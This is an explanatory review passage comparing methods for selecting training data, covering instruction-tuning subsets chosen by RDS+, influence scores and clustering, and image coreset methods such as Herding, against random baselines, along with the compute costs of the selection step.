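In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the matching methods real examples of the target tasks. They selected 326,000 samples from a pool of 5.8 million to cover seven benchmarks at once, then trained Llama-2-7B on them.

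| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 41.3 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| NV-Embed (text embeddings) | 45.3 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 |
| GTR (text embeddings) | 48.0 |
| Tülu 2 (mixture chosen by people) | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ provides the strongest evidence that selected subsets can beat random ones. It represents each sample by an average of the model's last-layer activations that gives later tokens more weight, then ranks candidates by cosine similarity to the target examples. It beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points and came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool. Because it uses no SAE, it would make a good ordinary-embedding baseline for a method like MoNA.

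The size of RDS+'s lead here also depends on the random baseline. Drawing equally from each source scored three points higher than drawing from the pool as a whole, so RDS+ leads by 3.4 points over the first baseline and 6.4 over the second. With a newer pool and Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over balanced random selection was only 1.4 points. RDS+ can also do worse than random selection if it matches the wrong target. When the target examples in this setup were replaced with Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, RDS+ fell to 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection.

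Other recent papers report gains on smaller pools or with new selection scores. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the official model trained on all of it, while models trained on the paper's own selection did better. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) chose 10,000 samples from each of three pools and beat the best rival method by about 1% to 3% in relative terms. The rivals included random selection and ZIP, and every method used the same training settings. On an average score of 50, these gains are 0.5 to 1.5 points, so their significance depends heavily on how much scores vary between repeated runs.

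### Why a single ranking loses variety

A score computed for one sample at a time cannot account for what the model already learns from the other selected samples. Suppose a pool contains problems on fractions and geometry. The first fractions problem is worth 5 points and the first geometry problem is worth 4, but each further problem on the same topic is worth half as much as the one before. If the problems are scored individually, every fractions problem ranks above every geometry problem, so the top four are all fractions problems. Together they are worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625, or about 9.4 points, while two problems from each topic are worth 7.5 + 6, or 13.5 points.

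*Train on Validation* tested whether selected subsets beat random ones, using an influence-based score. Influence estimates multiply a candidate's gradient by a target example's gradient, and the product is the same in either order. The method can therefore train briefly on the target examples and measure how much the model's predictions change on the candidates, without calculating a separate gradient for every candidate.

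Jain and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, with pools of 36,864 instruction samples and 1,024 target examples. They compared training sets of only the highest-scoring samples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. The half-random sets gave a lower loss on the target task in three of the five setups. Using only the top scorers did better in the other two, where the target dataset was Slim Orca and the pools included other data.

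If the scores reliably measured the value of a whole set, replacing half of the top-scoring samples with random ones should have done harm in all five setups. Jain and colleagues point out that each score estimates the benefit of adding a sample to a random set. A set of only top-scoring samples isn't random, so the estimates become less accurate, and the set also has less variety. Including random samples helps with both problems.

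The scores were still useful, since half-random sets generally beat fully random ones. In some cases they improved results as much as doubling the number of samples did. The gain was small when the pool and target came from the same dataset, where random samples already matched the target. These results are averages over ten runs, but they measure loss rather than the quality of the model's answers.

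Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured the loss of variety directly. They tested five scores that favour difficult samples on three multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. To see why, they sorted each dataset into clusters by the model's activations and compared the share of the pool in each cluster, $P(j)$, with the share of the selected subset, $Q(j)$. With $M = (P+Q)/2$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

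$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\ln\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\ln\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

For a pool split evenly between two clusters, a subset split 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.005, and a subset drawn entirely from one cluster has a divergence of 0.22. Random subsets had the lowest average divergence in every setting. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

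Part of that correlation probably comes from subset size, since a larger subset tends to resemble the pool more closely and trains a better model. Calculating the correlation separately for each size would remove this effect. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that coverage causes the gains.

They also used the idea to select data, forming as many clusters as the budget allows and taking one random sample from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this method did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 samples from Tülu 3, a much more varied collection, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6 on MMLU against 61.2 for random selection, but 31.8 against 36.5 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Choosing the most difficult sample from each cluster instead of a random one did not improve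 the results. The same clustering would be a natural control for SAE-GreedSelect, which selects samples to cover SAE features.

### Selection for image classifiers

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 methods for selecting coresets, which are small subsets meant to stand in for the full dataset. They used four image datasets, with three seeds for most results. When they compared subsets of equal size, herding was the one method with a clear advantage at small sizes. This 2009 method picks images whose average features stay close to the average for their class. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, it beat random selection by 3.9 points.

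Methods that selected the hardest images did very badly when the subset was small. One of them, EL2N, keeps the images with the largest prediction errors early in training. With 5% of CIFAR-10, EL2N reached 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.5%. The pattern was similar on retinal scans, where a random 5% came within one percentage point of full-data accuracy and EL2N reached only 27.7%.

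Baselines can also be wrong because of coding errors. Liu and Han found a reversed step in a widely used library's version of Herding, which made it pick the farthest image instead of the nearest. Correcting this raised accuracy with a 10% subset of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%. A new method no better than the corrected Herding could therefore have appeared almost six points better when compared with the faulty version.

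Random selection is hardest to beat when the subset is large. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) explains that large datasets contain many redundant examples, so a random subset often covers most of the useful information, but random selection tends to do worse when the subset is less than 10% of the pool. In *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), random subsets of CIFAR-10 gave 94.3% accuracy with 70% of the images, 90.9% with 30% and 79.1% with 10%. The paper reports that its own method, which scores images using concepts described in words, gave higher accuracy than random selection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

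### What the scores cost

Most scoring methods have to run a model over the whole pool, however few samples they keep. Training on a sample takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so the two epochs that Ivison and colleagues used take six times as much as scoring. If samples in the pool and the subset have similar lengths, scoring 5.8 million samples takes as much computation as training on about 970,000. Selecting and training on 10,000 samples then takes about 98 times as much computation as training on a random 10,000. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, RDS+ was worth the extra computation only when they selected around 326,000 samples or more.

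Other methods need more computation. LESS required too much computation for Ivison and colleagues to run it on their full pool. Four of the five difficulty scores that Pandia and colleagues tested require training on the full dataset first, which uses up the computation that selection was supposed to save. DiverseEvol took Xia and colleagues five to seven days on eight graphics cards, and they gave up on another method that would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 cards.

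Liu and Han measured selection and training time together and considered how else that time could be used. On Tiny ImageNet, selecting 10% of the images with Herding and training on them took 2.65 times as long as training on a random 10%. A random 14% would have matched Herding's accuracy, and the time spent on selection would have allowed training on a random 30%. Across 54 combinations of scoring method, dataset and subset size, every method took longer than random selection. The method was also less accurate in 34 cases, and it improved accuracy by more than one point in only nine.

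They then set eight time budgets each for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and let every method use its best combination of subset size and training length. No scoring method won at any of the 16 budgets. The winners were class-balanced random subsets, a new random subset in every epoch, and training on all the data for fewer epochs. At the smallest budgets, the scoring methods could not win because selection alone would have taken too long. But even if Herding's selection had taken no time, the winners would have been the same.

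Reusing scores reduces the compute needed for selection, and one set of activations can serve many target tasks. Ivison and colleagues found that smaller models could also select good data. Scoring only part of the pool saves compute too. In a small trial on Tiny ImageNet, Liu and Han applied Herding to a random half of the images. It kept 92% of its advantage over random selection when choosing 5% of the dataset, and 73% when choosing 10%.

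Selection can be easier to justify when labels are the main expense, as in IDEAL. Matching a random 14% of Tiny ImageNet with a selected 10% would save 4,000 labels, which could easily justify a few hours of computing. Herding could not provide that saving in this experiment because the model behind it had been trained on labels for the whole dataset. Labels used to compute a method's scores have to be counted against any labels it saves.
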